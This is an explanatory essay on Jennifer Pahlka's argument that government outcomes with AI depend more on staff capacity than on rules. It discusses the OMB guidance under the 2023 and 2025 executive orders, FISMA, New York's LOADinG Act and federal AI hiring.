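# Jennifer Pahlka on AI rules and government's capacity to carry them out

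## Who Jennifer Pahlka is and what she claims about AI rules

Jennifer Pahlka (born 1969) is an American author and former White House technology official who writes about why governments fail to carry out their own policies. Her book *Recoding America* appeared in June 2023, a few months before President Biden signed an executive order on artificial intelligence, and she has since applied the book's argument to AI. She holds that an agency's results with AI will depend mostly on its people and their freedom to use judgement, and much less on rules, though she does want some rules. Her main statements on AI concern government's own use of it, such as software that reads handwritten addresses for the Postal Service.

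### Career

Pahlka's first job after college, in 1992, was at the front desk of a child welfare agency, filing paperwork. She later ran the Game Developers Conference for eight years and then Web 2.0, a conference on the new web companies. In The AI Policy Podcast's *Jennifer Pahlka on Reforming Government for the AI Era* (2026), she recalled that officials became interested and asked what a "Gov 2.0" would look like. The early answers amounted to putting the Environmental Protection Agency on Twitter, which she thought rather insubstantial. In 2009 she founded Code for America, a nonprofit that brought technologists into city and county governments. The technologists built small things quickly and tested them with users early, whereas government software usually went through years of purchasing and development before any user saw it.

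In June 2013 Pahlka took a year's leave to become US deputy chief technology officer. She had just seen the Government Digital Service in London, a central unit that was changing how the British state built and bought software, and she took the job on the promise of starting something like it. Progress was slow, but the failed launch of HealthCare.gov, the federal health insurance website, gave the White House a reason to act that autumn. In a 2026 interview with ChinaTalk, *State Capacity for the AI Era*, Pahlka said she doubts the new unit, the US Digital Service, would exist without that failure. She also said that she was not on the team that rescued the website, and that the unit claimed the rescue as its own only afterwards. The service opened in August 2014, after she had left. In January 2025 the second Trump administration turned it into the US DOGE Service.

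She also spent four years on the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon, and contributed to its report on how the military buys software. On visits to bases, she met people who struggled, under heavy constraints, to do things that should not have been hard.

Pahlka returns most often to her experience of California's unemployment insurance crisis. In the summer of 2020 she worked with the state's Employment Development Department, which had a huge backlog of pandemic claims. Her essay *AI meets the cascade of rigidity* (2024) reports that a handful of the department's roughly 5,000 staff understood individual pieces of its computer systems, but nobody understood how the pieces worked together. Plenty of people did understand the request for proposals for a replacement system, a purchase that had been under way for eleven years. In her Senate testimony of January 2024, *Jennifer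 Pahlka on harnessing AI to improve government services and customer experience*, she also said that close to 10,000 pages of regulations governed the programme, and one claims processor still called himself "the new guy" after 17 years.

Pahlka now works on the Recoding America Fund, which pays for and organises efforts at government reform. The idea grew out of her book tour, where people kept telling her that her recommendations had no political force behind them. Kumar Garg of Renaissance Philanthropy suggested that she raise money to create that force. When ChinaTalk interviewed her, the fund had just under $40 million of a planned $120 million, which was meant to last six years.

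### The thesis of *Recoding America*

The book is about laws that pass and then achieve much less than lawmakers intended. Pahlka attributes this to government rewarding its staff more for following procedure than for getting the result the procedure is meant to produce. She told the Senate that a civil servant's career prospects depend more on compliance than on outcomes, and that adding rules usually makes this worse.

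Pahlka said in UX Magazine's *Friction is the feature* that during the pandemic, California relied even more on fraud checks that did nothing to prevent fraud and kept legitimate claimants from their money. The department's leaders found the checks very difficult to drop because officials who skipped them took a personal risk. Oversight bodies would ask whether the department had followed the prescribed steps and were much less interested in whether the steps worked.

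Pahlka says this happens because many public servants believe the process they manage protects the public from something bad. She doesn't think they are lazy or stupid, and she says they are sometimes right. She borrows a distinction from the US Navy: at the back of a submarine, the crew must follow procedure exactly because a mistake could blow up the vessel, while at the front, they steer through waters they cannot see and sometimes have to improvise. Pahlka complains that government treats too much of its work like the back of the submarine.

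Pahlka raises a difficulty with her own thesis. Judging staff by outcomes requires someone to decide which outcome counts, and legislators often settle on procedures because they cannot agree on a goal. She told ChinaTalk that one legislator may want a health programme to keep people out of emergency rooms while another may want it to hold down costs, and that the rules are what they have in common. In such cases the attachment to process starts in the legislature, and changing how agencies treat their staff would not remove it.

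### How a rule reaches agency staff

Pahlka often writes about state capacity, which is a government's ability to achieve its policy goals, and about mandates and constraints. A mandate requires an agency to do something, and a constraint limits what the agency may do or prescribes how it must do it. Pahlka compares mandates to a car's accelerator and constraints to its brakes. The 2023 AI executive order, Executive Order 14110, contained both. Its requirement that each federal agency have a Chief AI Officer was a mandate, and its requirements that agencies consult the public and study the effects on equity when they applied AI were constraints.

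In the United States, such instructions start either with Congress, which passes a law, or with the president, who can sign an order directing the executive branch. An order needs no vote, and a later president can withdraw it. President Trump rescinded Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, as Jankowski noted in *US federal AI regulation is now a four-year on/off cycle* (2025).

Laws and executive orders don't usually specify what a caseworker or programmer should do day to day. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) first writes guidance on how agencies should apply the policy. Each department then turns that guidance into its own memo, and the agencies, bureaus and divisions beneath it do the same, each memo a little more specific than the one above. The teams at the end of this chain, which build software, hire people or sign contracts, need approval from several layers of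 managers and compliance officers before they can launch even a simple website. In practice, a team may be bound by a memo four or five steps removed from anything the president or Congress wrote, and may have no easy way to tell which parts of it the law requires.

### Two questions inside "AI regulation"

The phrase "AI regulation" covers both rules for government's own use of AI and rules for companies that build or sell it. The rules for government determine, for example, whether a benefits agency may use a model to sort claims and what it must check first. Pahlka worries that government will restrict itself too much with these rules. The rules for companies apply to businesses that include frontier AI developers, which make the most capable general-purpose models. Government has to be able to inspect these companies and enforce the rules.

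Official documents often mix the two. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, says Biden's order directed agencies to adopt new guidelines, employ AI officers and, in some cases, go ahead with regulatory proposals. The more recent Executive Order 14409 falls mainly under the second question. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Strengthening EO 14409's Approach to Frontier AI Through Independent Assessment*, it sets up a classified government assessment of AI models' cyber capabilities and a way to choose "trusted partners" for early access to frontier models, while keeping to a voluntary approach.

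Pahlka's 2024 essay acknowledges that documents like Biden's order usually deal with the private sector as well, but limits its concern to "exclusively the use of AI within government operations". She told the Senate that constraints are "an important conversation" and that AI safety experts are better placed than she is to have it. The AI law she attacks most sharply in 2026 also concerns government's own use of AI. It is a New York measure that, as she describes it to ChinaTalk, forbids changing a public servant's job because of AI, and she calls it a terrible mistake.

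The two questions meet in purchasing, since a government that buys AI can set terms for the seller. Pahlka wants firmer rules here. Agencies often lack practical access to their own data because a vendor controls it, and Pahlka told senators that government must write "the rules of the road" for vendors. Such rules are quite different from a law on how companies train or release their models, but her support for them suggests that she doesn't oppose rules in general.

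### Her statements on AI, 2023 to 2026

- 2023: With the Stanford law professor Daniel Ho, Pahlka writes to OMB about its draft guidance on the AI executive order. The letter warns that sensible guardrails can turn into barriers inside an overburdened bureaucracy.
- 10 January 2024: She testifies before the Senate committee on homeland security and governmental affairs about AI in public services.
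- 24 September 2024: *AI meets the cascade of rigidity* appears in *The Digitalist Papers*, a collection on AI and democracy. It is her fullest treatment of the subject.
- February 2025: DFD's *5 questions for Jennifer Pahlka* (2025), a newsletter interview, takes in what it would require to bring AI into government.
- March 2025: She records Conversations with Tyler's *Jennifer Pahlka on Reforming Government (Ep. 238)* with the economist Tyler Cowen, mostly on bureaucratic renewal and DOGE, with some questions on advanced AI.
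- 5 February 2026: The AI Policy Podcast releases its interview, in which she talks at length about AI as a tool for government reform.
- 2026: She returns to the OMB letter in the ChinaTalk interview and warns that governments may lock in rules before they understand what AI can do.

Pahlka told ChinaTalk that the letter restated the essay. But the letter was published first, and the essay cites it in a footnote.

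In 2023 and 2024, Pahlka mostly warned about new rules on AI. By 2026 she was spending more time on what AI could do about old rules, such as helping an official find out whether a tiresome procedure comes from a statute or a forgotten memo.

The front page of Pahlka's newsletter, *Eating Policy* (2025), lists posts from April to September 2025, and none of their titles mentions AI. Two posts are against the Paperwork Reduction Act, one is on what DOGE left undone, two are on clearing out old policy, and others are on party politics and student aid. In November, Pahlka (2025) shared another post, on New York City's civil service hiring. These subjects match the general half of her case, which is about accumulated procedure and too few capable staff. The half about AI appears in the testimony, the essay and the interviews.

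### The argument step by step

Pahlka does not set out her case as a formal argument. Put in order, and at the strength she gives it, it runs like this:

1. Government will have to use AI, because the public's needs and expectations are outgrowing its ability to meet them.
2. AI in government carries real risks, and some constraints on it are necessary.
3. Constraints tend to grow stricter and more literal as they pass down a hierarchy, an effect she calls the cascade of rigidity. Agencies will therefore err more often by failing to use AI than by using it recklessly.
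4. Mandates do not make up for this, because ordering an agency to use AI does not give it the means.
5. Telling a good use of AI from a bad one takes people who understand the agency's systems, its goals and the technology, and who have the authority to act on what they know.
6. Therefore the results of government AI will depend on capacity far more than on rules, and political leaders should put much more of their effort into building capacity.

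To support the first premise, she points to how badly some services already work. She told the Senate that about one in six decisions on eligibility for SNAP, the federal food assistance programme, is substantively wrong, or 44% if procedural errors are included. She argues that anyone worried about biased algorithms should compare them with that record. The figures show that the present system is poor, but not that AI would improve it, and Pahlka concedes that a bad application could make matters worse.

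The argument for the fifth premise is better. An agency can buy an AI tool that complies with all the guidance and still not know what problem the tool should solve. Pahlka saw something similar with blockchain, which agencies and others adopted without a clear purpose. Compliance therefore does not guarantee a good result. She told the senators that rushing into AI would not guarantee one either.

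"We need constraints on the use of AI," Pahlka writes in the essay, adding that loosening them too far would be neither practical nor desirable. In the testimony she even says that Biden's order struck a reasonable balance. She does not claim that all regulation must fail. Her analogy is people who obsess over the safety features of cars and forget about driver education and licensing. It is a good analogy, though licensing is itself a rule that works by making drivers competent.

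"Far more" is also a practitioner's judgement. Pahlka argues from cases, many of them her own, and does not measure how much of an agency's success comes from its staff and how much from its rules. The two are hard to separate anyway, because she counts removing old rules on hiring and purchasing as a way to build capacity. Her claim therefore depends heavily on the third premise. If constraints kept their original flexibility all the way down to the people who apply them, the wording that the White House or Congress chose would matter much more than she allows.

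## How reasonable AI rules turn into barriers inside agencies

The cascade of rigidity can turn a flexible law into a fixed list of duties by the time it reaches agency staff. Pahlka's main example is the Federal Information Security Management Act (FISMA), which governs how agencies protect software and data from hackers.

### From a menu to a checklist

As Pahlka describes it, FISMA offers a menu of some 300 security measures, known as controls. A competent team should choose the ones that suit its system, put them in place and test them. In practice, she says, teams routinely have to implement all 300 before they can launch. This adds months and sometimes years to a project and takes time away from testing, so she thinks the way agencies apply the law makes government systems less secure.

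The trouble starts when the team asks compliance officers to approve a shorter list. The officers' job is to protect the agency, and they gain nothing by agreeing. If hackers later get in, the officers will remember that the team left out controls 210 to 244, and the team's reasons won't count for much. Most of the managers who must also sign can't judge whether the plan is sound, so they would have to take the word of a team they may never have met. Everyone who signs is therefore safer requiring the full list, even if that is worse for the system.

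Pahlka calls such a process a vetocracy, because any one reviewer can block a plan. Suppose, in an example that is not hers, that six reviewers each independently accept a tailored plan with probability 0.9. The chance that all six accept it is 0.9 to the sixth power, or about 53%. If each accepts with probability 0.8, the chance falls to about 26%. Cutting the number of reviewers from six to three would then raise it to about 51%, nearly as high as with six reviewers at 0.9. Real reviewers influence each other, and where they tend to agree, the plan's chances are better than this. But a team with a deadline may well decide the odds are too low to propose a tailored plan.

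Rigidity can also come from misreading guidance. Pahlka's 2023 letter to OMB, on Stanford RegLab letterhead, mentions outdated and ineffective software on modern GPS satellites. The software was there because people mistook an off-hand example in policy guidance for a requirement. Congress had not asked for it. Pahlka's essay appears to refer to the same case when it mentions a team at the defence contractor Raytheon "crippled by the requirement for an ESB", or enterprise service bus, a program that passes messages between other programs.

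Clearer guidance might have prevented the GPS mistake, but it would help much less with FISMA, where a team can know that many controls are optional and still fail to get a shorter list approved. Pahlka relies on what government technologists say about their work. She does not say how often agencies approve tailored security plans, which would be the obvious way to check her account.

### The safeguards in the 2023 AI executive order

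Pahlka expected the 2023 AI executive order to follow the same pattern. She lists four of its safeguards: public consultation, studies of effects on equity, a way to appeal the AI's decision, and a right to opt out of AI. They sounded reasonable to her until she imagined a cautious agency applying them.

Her test case is the Postal Service, which has used machines to read addresses since the 1960s. She takes the example from law professors Daniel Ho and Nicholas Bagley. Read literally, the safeguards would let customers refuse to have a machine read their envelopes, or appeal its reading. The Postal Service could not function if it had to stop using the machines until it met every requirement.

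The example was out of date when the essay appeared in September 2024. Six months earlier, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) had set out the final guidance under the order. The opt-out applied only to AI whose output was "a principal basis" for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights or access to critical services. Reading an address to sort a letter hardly fits that description. Agencies had to offer the opt-out only "where practicable", and an agency's Chief AI Officer could waive it in cases of undue hardship. The guidance also may not bind the Postal Service. The example therefore works better as a warning about how a nervous official might read the rules than as an account of what they required.

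At least one official read early AI guidance that way. Pahlka reports that a policymaker running a healthcare data programme told researchers that certain programmes sending data to the agency could not use "algorithms". An algorithm is any step-by-step procedure for solving a problem, so the ban would have ruled out ordinary data analysis. The agency eventually sorted the matter out. This is a single anecdote about an unnamed person, but it is striking because no version of the order came close to banning algorithms.

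Pahlka objects to public consultation because of the delay. She cites a finding by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, that notice-and-comment rulemaking takes four years on average, and she calls such a delay "a death sentence" for an AI project. The letter to OMB cites the same figure but notes that it comes from 16 case-study rules and "limited information", and that other researchers put most rules at one to two years. More importantly, OMB's final guidance did not require rulemaking, which is the most formal method of consultation and the one that might take four years. An agency could instead consult people by watching them use the system or by handing out a "Tell Us About Your Experience" sheet.

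Pahlka's argument about equity studies is better supported. An earlier Biden order told agencies to assess equity, and 21 of the 25 agencies in one review reported serious problems with the data. Agencies often lack information on race or other demographic traits. Pahlka blames this largely on older safeguards, including the Privacy Act of 1974, which protects personal records, and the Paperwork Reduction Act, which limits how much information agencies can ask the public for. An official who is required to do an equity analysis, but restricted in collecting the data for it, can comply with both sets of rules by not using AI.

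The order's mandates could also add to the cascade. Pahlka says that much of a Chief AI Officer's work is approving purchases and writing further AI guidance for the agency. A post meant to promote AI therefore adds more memos and another required signature.

### What the letter asked for and how OMB responded

Pahlka and Ho signed the letter of 30 November 2023 with four others, including former California Supreme Court justice Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and a former official who had spent three decades at the Social Security Administration. They praised much of OMB's draft, especially its requirement that agencies test AI under real conditions. Their main complaint was that the draft treated nearly every use of AI in a benefits programme as a threat to people's rights.

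The draft's strictest rules covered AI that served as "a basis" for a decision affecting government benefits or services, and it didn't define those terms. According to Stanford RegLab, the rules could have reached campsite permits and the price a postal clerk charges for a parcel. They could also have covered software that merely digitises documents or helps staff search them. The letter uses the Internal Revenue Service to show what agencies lose by avoiding such tools. In 2023 its employees still typed in the digits from paper tax returns, which had contributed to a backlog of 10.2 million returns.

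OMB's *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (March 2024) explains how the office dealt with comments on its draft. OMB had received 208 submissions, so nobody can say how much this letter contributed. Under President Trump, OMB replaced the final guidance with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (April 2025).

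| Subject | What the letter wanted | March 2024 guidance | April 2025 guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI under the strictest rules | AI that is "the principal basis" for a decision | "A principal basis" | "A principal basis", in a single "high-impact" category |
| Consultation | Only where the AI affects outside groups, and without rulemaking | Required where appropriate; user tests or feedback forms can suffice | An option to submit feedback, where appropriate |
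| Negative feedback | Should not work as a veto | Agency drops the AI if it finds more harm than good | Agency uses feedback to inform its decisions |
| Appeals | Use existing procedures | Existing procedures can suffice | Existing procedures can suffice |
| Opt-outs | None for tools deep inside an agency's process | Where practicable, with waivers and an exception for fraud detection | No general right |
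| Bias | Allow AI that is less biased than the current process | Stop if the agency cannot adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination | Assess effects on civil rights and plan how to reduce harm |

OMB also gave agencies four more months to comply, moving the deadline from August to December 2024. It turned down a proposal to sort AI into several tiers of risk, saying its own approach was simpler and already singled out high-risk uses. The letter had asked for help with collecting demographic data, but OMB declined to ease the Paperwork Reduction Act or the Privacy Act, which it considered beyond the memo's scope, and told agencies to work with data they could already get.

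Most of these changes make the guidance harder to misread, which addresses the kind of mistake behind the GPS case. They do less about the incentives Pahlka describes in the FISMA case. For example, to waive a safeguard, a Chief AI Officer had to put the reasons in writing, report them to OMB within 30 days, certify the waiver every year and publish a summary. The officer could not delegate the decision. An official who applied the safeguard had to do none of this. The letter had warned that officials would hesitate to grant exceptions because they might attract scrutiny, and the final guidance increased that scrutiny.

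### The 2025 replacement and its effects

Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* points out that OMB's guidance under Biden's order stayed in force after Trump revoked the order in January 2025. OMB replaced the guidance on 3 April. The White House (2025) announcement quoted a federal technology official who, much as Pahlka had been doing, blamed slow adoption of AI largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes".

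The new guidance still kept much of the old. Agencies must test high-impact AI before they use it, assess its effects, monitor it and give people a chance to appeal. Brookings stresses this continuity, while the Federation of American Scientists describes the new model as more flexible and as giving agencies more control. Small pilots approved by the Chief AI Officer no longer have to meet the minimum safeguards.

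OMB now tells agencies to let trained officials "at the lowest appropriate level" accept the risk of using an AI system, and this is the change that bears most directly on Pahlka's argument. If agencies do this, a project will need fewer signatures. But in the same document, OMB also tells large agencies to write an AI strategy within 180 days, and all agencies to produce a compliance plan within 180 days and update their internal policies within 270. Every department therefore has to issue new documents, which could become as rigid as the old ones.

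Agencies have since reported many more uses of AI. Manhattan Institute's *New York’s LOADinG Act* puts the 2025 total at roughly 3,600, nearly 70% more than the year before. The new guidance can't be credited with all of that growth, because AI tools improved quickly over the same period. Nearly twice as many agencies were also taking part in the inventory as in 2023, so some of the growth may come from better reporting. The count covers uses of AI and not their results, so it doesn't show whether agencies wrongly denied fewer benefits or discriminated less.

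Agencies had to comply with the 2024 safeguards by 1 December of that year, and OMB withdrew the guidance four months later. That was too little time for a fair test of either Pahlka's prediction that the safeguards would block useful AI or the hope that they would prevent harm.

### The case for uniform safeguards

Civil-rights advocates focus on the person affected by the decision. Someone who applies for food assistance or asylum cannot go to a competitor, and may never learn that the agency used AI. Uniform minimum safeguards are meant to give that person notice, a check for bias and a way to reach a human, however much the agency likes its new system. If agencies can decide when the safeguards apply, the people who want to use the AI will also judge whether it is dangerous.

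OMB reports that commenters thought Chief AI Officers would have too much freedom to waive safeguards, and that some wanted to abolish waivers entirely. Others asked OMB to ban uses such as predictive policing and emotion recognition, which it refused to do. But it responded to the concern about waivers by introducing yearly certification and public summaries of them. This paperwork may discourage agencies from making sensible exceptions, but it also lets outsiders catch bad ones.

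Pahlka doesn't respond to these critics by name in her essay. Her closest answer is that an agency that tries to avoid all risk will stand still, which is also risky. She wants guidance to acknowledge this and to encourage civil servants to use their judgement. The letter she signed goes further, arguing that the amount of process should depend on the risk, and that individual notices and appeals are poor at correcting errors that run through a whole system. An agency might find more of those errors by comparing AI-assisted decisions with a representative set made without AI.

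That is a good suggestion, and it would protect people who never think of appealing. But it does not help a person who has just lost a benefit and needs their case reviewed, so it is better as an addition to appeals than as a substitute.

Pahlka's experience in California also shows a weakness in her prediction that agencies will err towards using too little AI. The officials who kept the state's useless fraud checks were trying to avoid blame rather than harm to the public. An agency that fears being accused of paying fraudsters could adopt a fraud-detection model too eagerly for the same reason. Her prediction seems right for tools that read documents or search files, but the case for safeguards that an agency cannot easily set aside is much stronger when a tool accuses people of fraud.

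### New York's law on AI and public jobs

In 2026 Pahlka shifted her warnings from guidance to legislation. She told ChinaTalk she worried that rules locked in too early would outlast the public's fear of AI, and gave New York's law on AI and public servants' jobs as an example.

The Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-Making in Government Act, or LOADinG Act, is a little narrower than the flat ban Pahlka describes. Under the New York State Legislature's 2026 amendments, the use of AI may not cause a public employee to lose a job, regular hours, wages or benefits, and an employer may not give an AI system duties that its employees currently perform. On its face, this would let a caseworker use AI as an aid while keeping the duty. Legislators also removed an early ban on transferring future duties before it took effect. But Pahlka is right on the point that matters most to her argument,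 that an agency cannot hand an existing duty to AI even if every employee keeps the same job and pay.

The Manhattan Institute, which opposes the job protections, reports that the June 2023 version of New York's bill dealt only with accountability and transparency. Legislators added the job protections in June 2024, three days before the bill passed. Since then the state has twice repealed requirements for impact assessments and human review before they took effect, and it has extended the job protections from state agencies to nearly every public employer. New York has therefore given up safeguards much like those in the Biden order while keeping the job protections.

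The statute itself strictly limits the transfer of duties, so this problem differs from the cascade of rigidity, though the cascade could make it worse. The law does not define "displacement", and the institute expects agency lawyers to read the term broadly because an agency that guesses wrong may face a union complaint. The institute has found no formal disputes under the law so far, but it notes that such cases often take a year or more to become public.

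The unions give several reasons for supporting the law. Empire Center's *Unions Reprogram NYS to Do Less with More*, another critical account, quotes a union officer who told lawmakers that workers needed protection from losing their jobs to AI. The teachers' union NYSUT (2025) argues that human judgement must come before automation in decisions that could alter people's lives. DC 37's *Making AI Work for Labor* (2026), from New York City's largest municipal union, says that workers' expertise and discretion disappear when employers leave decisions to machines.

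The last argument is close to Pahlka's case for letting public servants use their judgement, but she and the union disagree on the remedy. The ban on transferring duties treats deciding whether a family should receive help the same as copying the family's address from one form to another. The repealed requirement for human review would have addressed NYSUT's concern more directly and left agencies free to automate the copying.

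Pahlka hopes that New York will reconsider when neighbouring states with fewer restrictions start to outperform it. The state will have to revisit the law in any case, because the job protections expire on 1 July 2028 unless legislators renew them.

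## What she means by capacity and how she would build it

In her Senate testimony, Pahlka named two ways to build capacity: get more of the right people doing the right work, and safely reduce the burdens on them. *The How We Need Now* (Pahlka and Greenway, 2024) turned this into a four-part programme. Government should reform how it hires and fires, cut excess procedure, fund software so that staff can keep improving it, and test policies on a small scale while they are still easy to correct. Andrew Greenway is British, and the paper draws a good deal on British experience. The Recoding America Fund now works towards the same four goals.

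The parts of capacity depend on one another. A skilled engineer will achieve little in an agency that waits an average of nine months for permission under the Paperwork Reduction Act to collect information from the public.

### Hiring people who understand the problem

In 2017 the Defense Digital Service, a technology team at the Pentagon, held a contest to find security flaws in its software. Jack Cable beat 600 other researchers, and the team encouraged him to apply for a job. As Pahlka tells it in her essay, his résumé listed the programming tools he had used, while the job description asked for "a wide range of knowledge of computer requirements and techniques". The personnel officer saw no connection and rejected him. When the team objected, the personnel office advised Cable to sell computers at Best Buy for a few years and then reapply. He got the job only after a series of increasingly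 senior officials stepped in.

The hiring rules are meant to prevent nepotism and bias. To be safe, agencies leave the screening to personnel staff, and many officials wrongly believe that the law forbids data scientists to assess other data scientists. Yet Pahlka points out that the process now favours people with inside contacts.

She told the Senate that 90% of federal job announcements open to the public rely solely on a résumé review by a personnel generalist and the applicants' own ratings of their skills. Half of all hiring actions fail, she said, because managers reject the lists of candidates they receive. The later paper reports that 51% of such postings end in a job offer. These figures show that the process often fails, but they are weaker evidence of why, since a posting can also lapse when a budget shrinks or a good candidate goes elsewhere. Pahlka would have experts in the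 field assess the applicants. She says a federal pilot of this method produced better hires and happier managers, but she gives no numbers.

Pahlka wants government to hire people who can use AI models well, along with data engineers and product managers. A product manager decides what a piece of software should do for its users and what to build first. Without such staff, Pahlka says, officials who want to know what they might do with AI ask their vendors, and the conversation turns to a new contract. She doesn't think government needs many people who can build models. Agencies will nearly always use models that others have made, and companies such as OpenAI were offering model builders signing bonuses of $1 million.

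This advice has aged well. AI tools now write much of the code that agencies used to pay programmers for, so knowing what to build matters more. Pahlka told ChinaTalk that government contracts don't reflect the fall in the cost of software, and an agency with no technical staff will struggle to notice that it is overpaying. (An office that has to test frontier models for dangerous abilities may need more specialised people.)

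The best statistical support for hiring more staff comes from road building. Pahlka and Greenway cite work by Zachary Liscow of Yale, who found that one more state transport employee per thousand residents is associated with a 26% lower cost per mile of highway. Understaffed departments hand project management to consultants. The finding is a correlation, and well-run states may be better at both staffing and building, but it suggests that saving on staff can raise construction costs.

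### What happened to the AI hiring surge

The Biden administration announced a federal hiring surge for AI talent alongside its 2023 executive order. The Office of Personnel Management let agencies skip some of the usual steps for these jobs. Pahlka complained that the new authority did not let agencies share a pool of candidates, so each had to run a separate process for every position. By September 2024 she thought the surge was falling short.

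Brookings' *How DOGE’s modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* (2026) reports that a government task force had projected 750 hires in AI and supporting roles by September 2025. The Trump administration dismissed many recruits before then. Bennett's *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired By Biden* cites Angelica Quirarte, a recruiter who had helped hire about 250 AI experts in less than a year. In April 2025 she estimated that about 10% of them were still in government. The government lost recruits because many were still on probation and easy to fire, and others worked for the US Digital Service, which DOGE took over, or for 18F, a government technology office that the administration closed.

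Other experienced people left too. According to Fortune (2026), 386,826 workers left the federal government between January 2025 and January 2026, only about 17,000 of them through formal layoffs. NOTUS's *DOGE Is Officially Ending. Agencies Are Hiring Again* reports that about 20,000 technology workers left in 2025.

The administration then started recruiting technologists again. Its new programme, Tech Force, places early-career engineers in agencies for two years. It aimed to hire 1,000 and had 125 by mid-2026. By November it had about 500, according to Robles (2026), in *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks*, and FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). Newhouse (2026), in *After year of pushing employees out, OPM embraces familiar recruiting playbook*, found that OPM was returning to several of the Biden administration's methods, including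 job postings shared across agencies. Such shared postings are close to the pooled hiring Pahlka had asked for.

A weakness of two-year appointments is that colleagues who dislike a change can wait for the newcomers to leave. Brookings argues that agencies need permanent technical staff and better careers for them. A House bill would make it easier for the engineers to stay, as Newhouse (2026) explains in *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs*.

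Agencies still adopted AI after losing these people. By April 2026, 1,818 of the roughly 3,600 AI uses in the government's inventory were in operation or on trial, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*. This counts against any claim that agencies must hire many experts to adopt AI, but it doesn't show whether they are buying tools without a clear purpose, as Pahlka worries.

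### One AI tool under two ways of funding

Suppose a state wants an AI tool that reads the documents attached to unemployment claims and tells staff what is missing. Under the project model, officials first spend a year or more writing down everything the tool must do. They then ask for bids and choose a contractor, whose large team builds the tool as specified. Claims staff test it briefly near the end. The tool then moves to a maintenance budget and most of the developers leave. If the tool later starts misreading payslips because employers have changed the layout, the agency has to negotiate a change to the contract or go back to the legislature for money to modernise.

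Under the product model, a small team begins by sitting with claims processors to find out what delays claims. It tests the riskiest assumption first, perhaps whether an AI model can read a crumpled payslip photographed on a phone. If the model can't, the state has lost a few weeks. If it can, the team gives the tool to one office, measures its mistakes and then extends it to others. Contractors may still write much of the code, but the agency's own staff direct them, and the team stays on after the launch.

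The difference matters more for AI than for most software, because an AI system's accuracy can change when the people or documents it handles change. A single test before launch would miss such a change. Pahlka cites research on medical AI that worked well on one hospital's patients but very differently on another's.

Pahlka also says the product model costs less in the long run, which she illustrates with graphs she calls fictional. Whether it does depends on the costs involved and how often the agency would otherwise rebuild its software. If a project costs *B* to build and *m* a year to maintain, and the agency has to rebuild it every *T* years, its average annual cost is *B/T + m*. A permanent team that costs *p* a year is cheaper when *p < B/T + m*. With invented figures of $30 million to build, $1 million a year to maintain and $5 million a year for the team, the team is cheaper only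 if the agency would otherwise rebuild more often than every seven and a half years. Many agencies keep their systems much longer than that, which can make the project model look cheaper, but claimants and staff then have to put up with bad software.

Some evidence comes from a fund in New South Wales, Australia, that Pahlka and Greenway describe. It capped bids at A$20 million and expected teams to adapt as they learned. By mid-2023 it had backed nearly 300 projects, with an average return of nearly three times the cost, according to the state's own figures.

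Pahlka and Greenway are still happy for government to buy standard payroll or office software. An off-the-shelf language model probably belongs in the same category, but the claims tool built around it doesn't, because the tool has to follow the agency's own rules and change with them.

Agencies can't switch to the product model by themselves. Congress decides how they are funded, and contracting staff are used to buying fixed quantities. Pahlka told senators about Jez Humble, a government engineer who tried to buy cloud computing, which is billed by use. The contracting officer needed to know exactly how much he wanted. After two hours the officer explained, "We put in an order for 100 sandbags, we get 100 sandbags."

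### Simplifying the rules

New Jersey's unemployment insurance programme has 7,119 pages of active regulations. Pahlka told ChinaTalk that nobody can properly administer a programme like that, especially when a crisis multiplies claims by ten or twenty. Mapping the rules by hand would take enormous work, but AI could quickly find the duplicates and conflicts and draft a shorter version. Officials in Ohio have already used AI to identify two million words that they could readily cut from the state code.

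Legislators and officials would still have to adopt the shorter rules. Pahlka says AI can rewrite a law but cannot get it passed, and she offers this as some comfort to people who fear AI will take over government. She is much more worried about using AI to cope with existing complexity. In her testimony, she warned against a system so complicated that one algorithm communicates with another and people can no longer follow it.

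Pahlka and Greenway want leaders to ask of each procedure what harm it is meant to prevent, whether it does so in practice, and whether the protection is worth the burden. AI can help gather evidence on the first two questions. The third requires a judgement about whose interests matter, and someone usually benefits from each procedure.

New Jersey also complicates Pahlka's argument. The same paper praises the state's unemployment team for improving its online service every few days during and after the pandemic, so a capable team achieved a good deal before anyone cut the 7,119 pages. The pages are still a problem for staff who apply them to difficult claims, but waiting for legislators to simplify the law would have been a mistake.

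### Testing a policy before fixing it

The paper's main example of testing and learning is Universal Credit, which merged six British welfare payments into one. By Pahlka and Greenway's account, the programme spent £425 million over three years and went through five leaders without delivering a working service to any claimant. The government then gave the job to a new team of about 15 people, including policy experts, software developers and frontline staff. They started with 100 claimants in one small area of south London.

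Within weeks, the team found problems. The definition of a "couple", for instance, had consequences the policy's designers had not foreseen. When the minister watched a video of a couple struggling with the service, he changed the policy on the spot. The change required little rework because the team had not yet built the national system or trained staff to run it. Universal Credit now serves more than five million households, and it coped with a sudden rise in claims during the pandemic.

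The minister could do this because secondary legislation allowed the team to experiment within a small area. If lawmakers spell out each step in a statute, an American agency may be unable to test this way, however good its staff are.

### Enablement

Pahlka calls her general approach enablement. A congressional office once asked her how to force an agency to perform better. She suggested that the staffers ask the agency what was preventing it from delivering. The agency turned out to have almost no flexibility in its spending, because a slow process fixed each project's budget far in advance. Pahlka proposed a working capital fund, a pool of money that an agency can draw on as needs arise, and the staffers agreed. She does not claim that this would solve all the agency's problems.

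An agency given more freedom may not use it. Congress already grants agencies quicker ways to hire and buy, but Pahlka and Greenway report that officials rarely use them. If they do, an inspector general, the agency's internal watchdog, may decide years later that they had no good reason to depart from normal practice. Pahlka and Greenway want inspectors general to allow for reasonable judgement, and they think this mostly requires a change of habits rather than new laws.

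On a larger scale, enablement means laws that set a goal and let the agency work out how to reach it. If the goal of unemployment insurance is to get people back to work, officials could ask whether it helps to investigate exactly why each claimant left their last job. Pahlka told ChinaTalk that those checks take an enormous amount of administrative effort and may make little difference.

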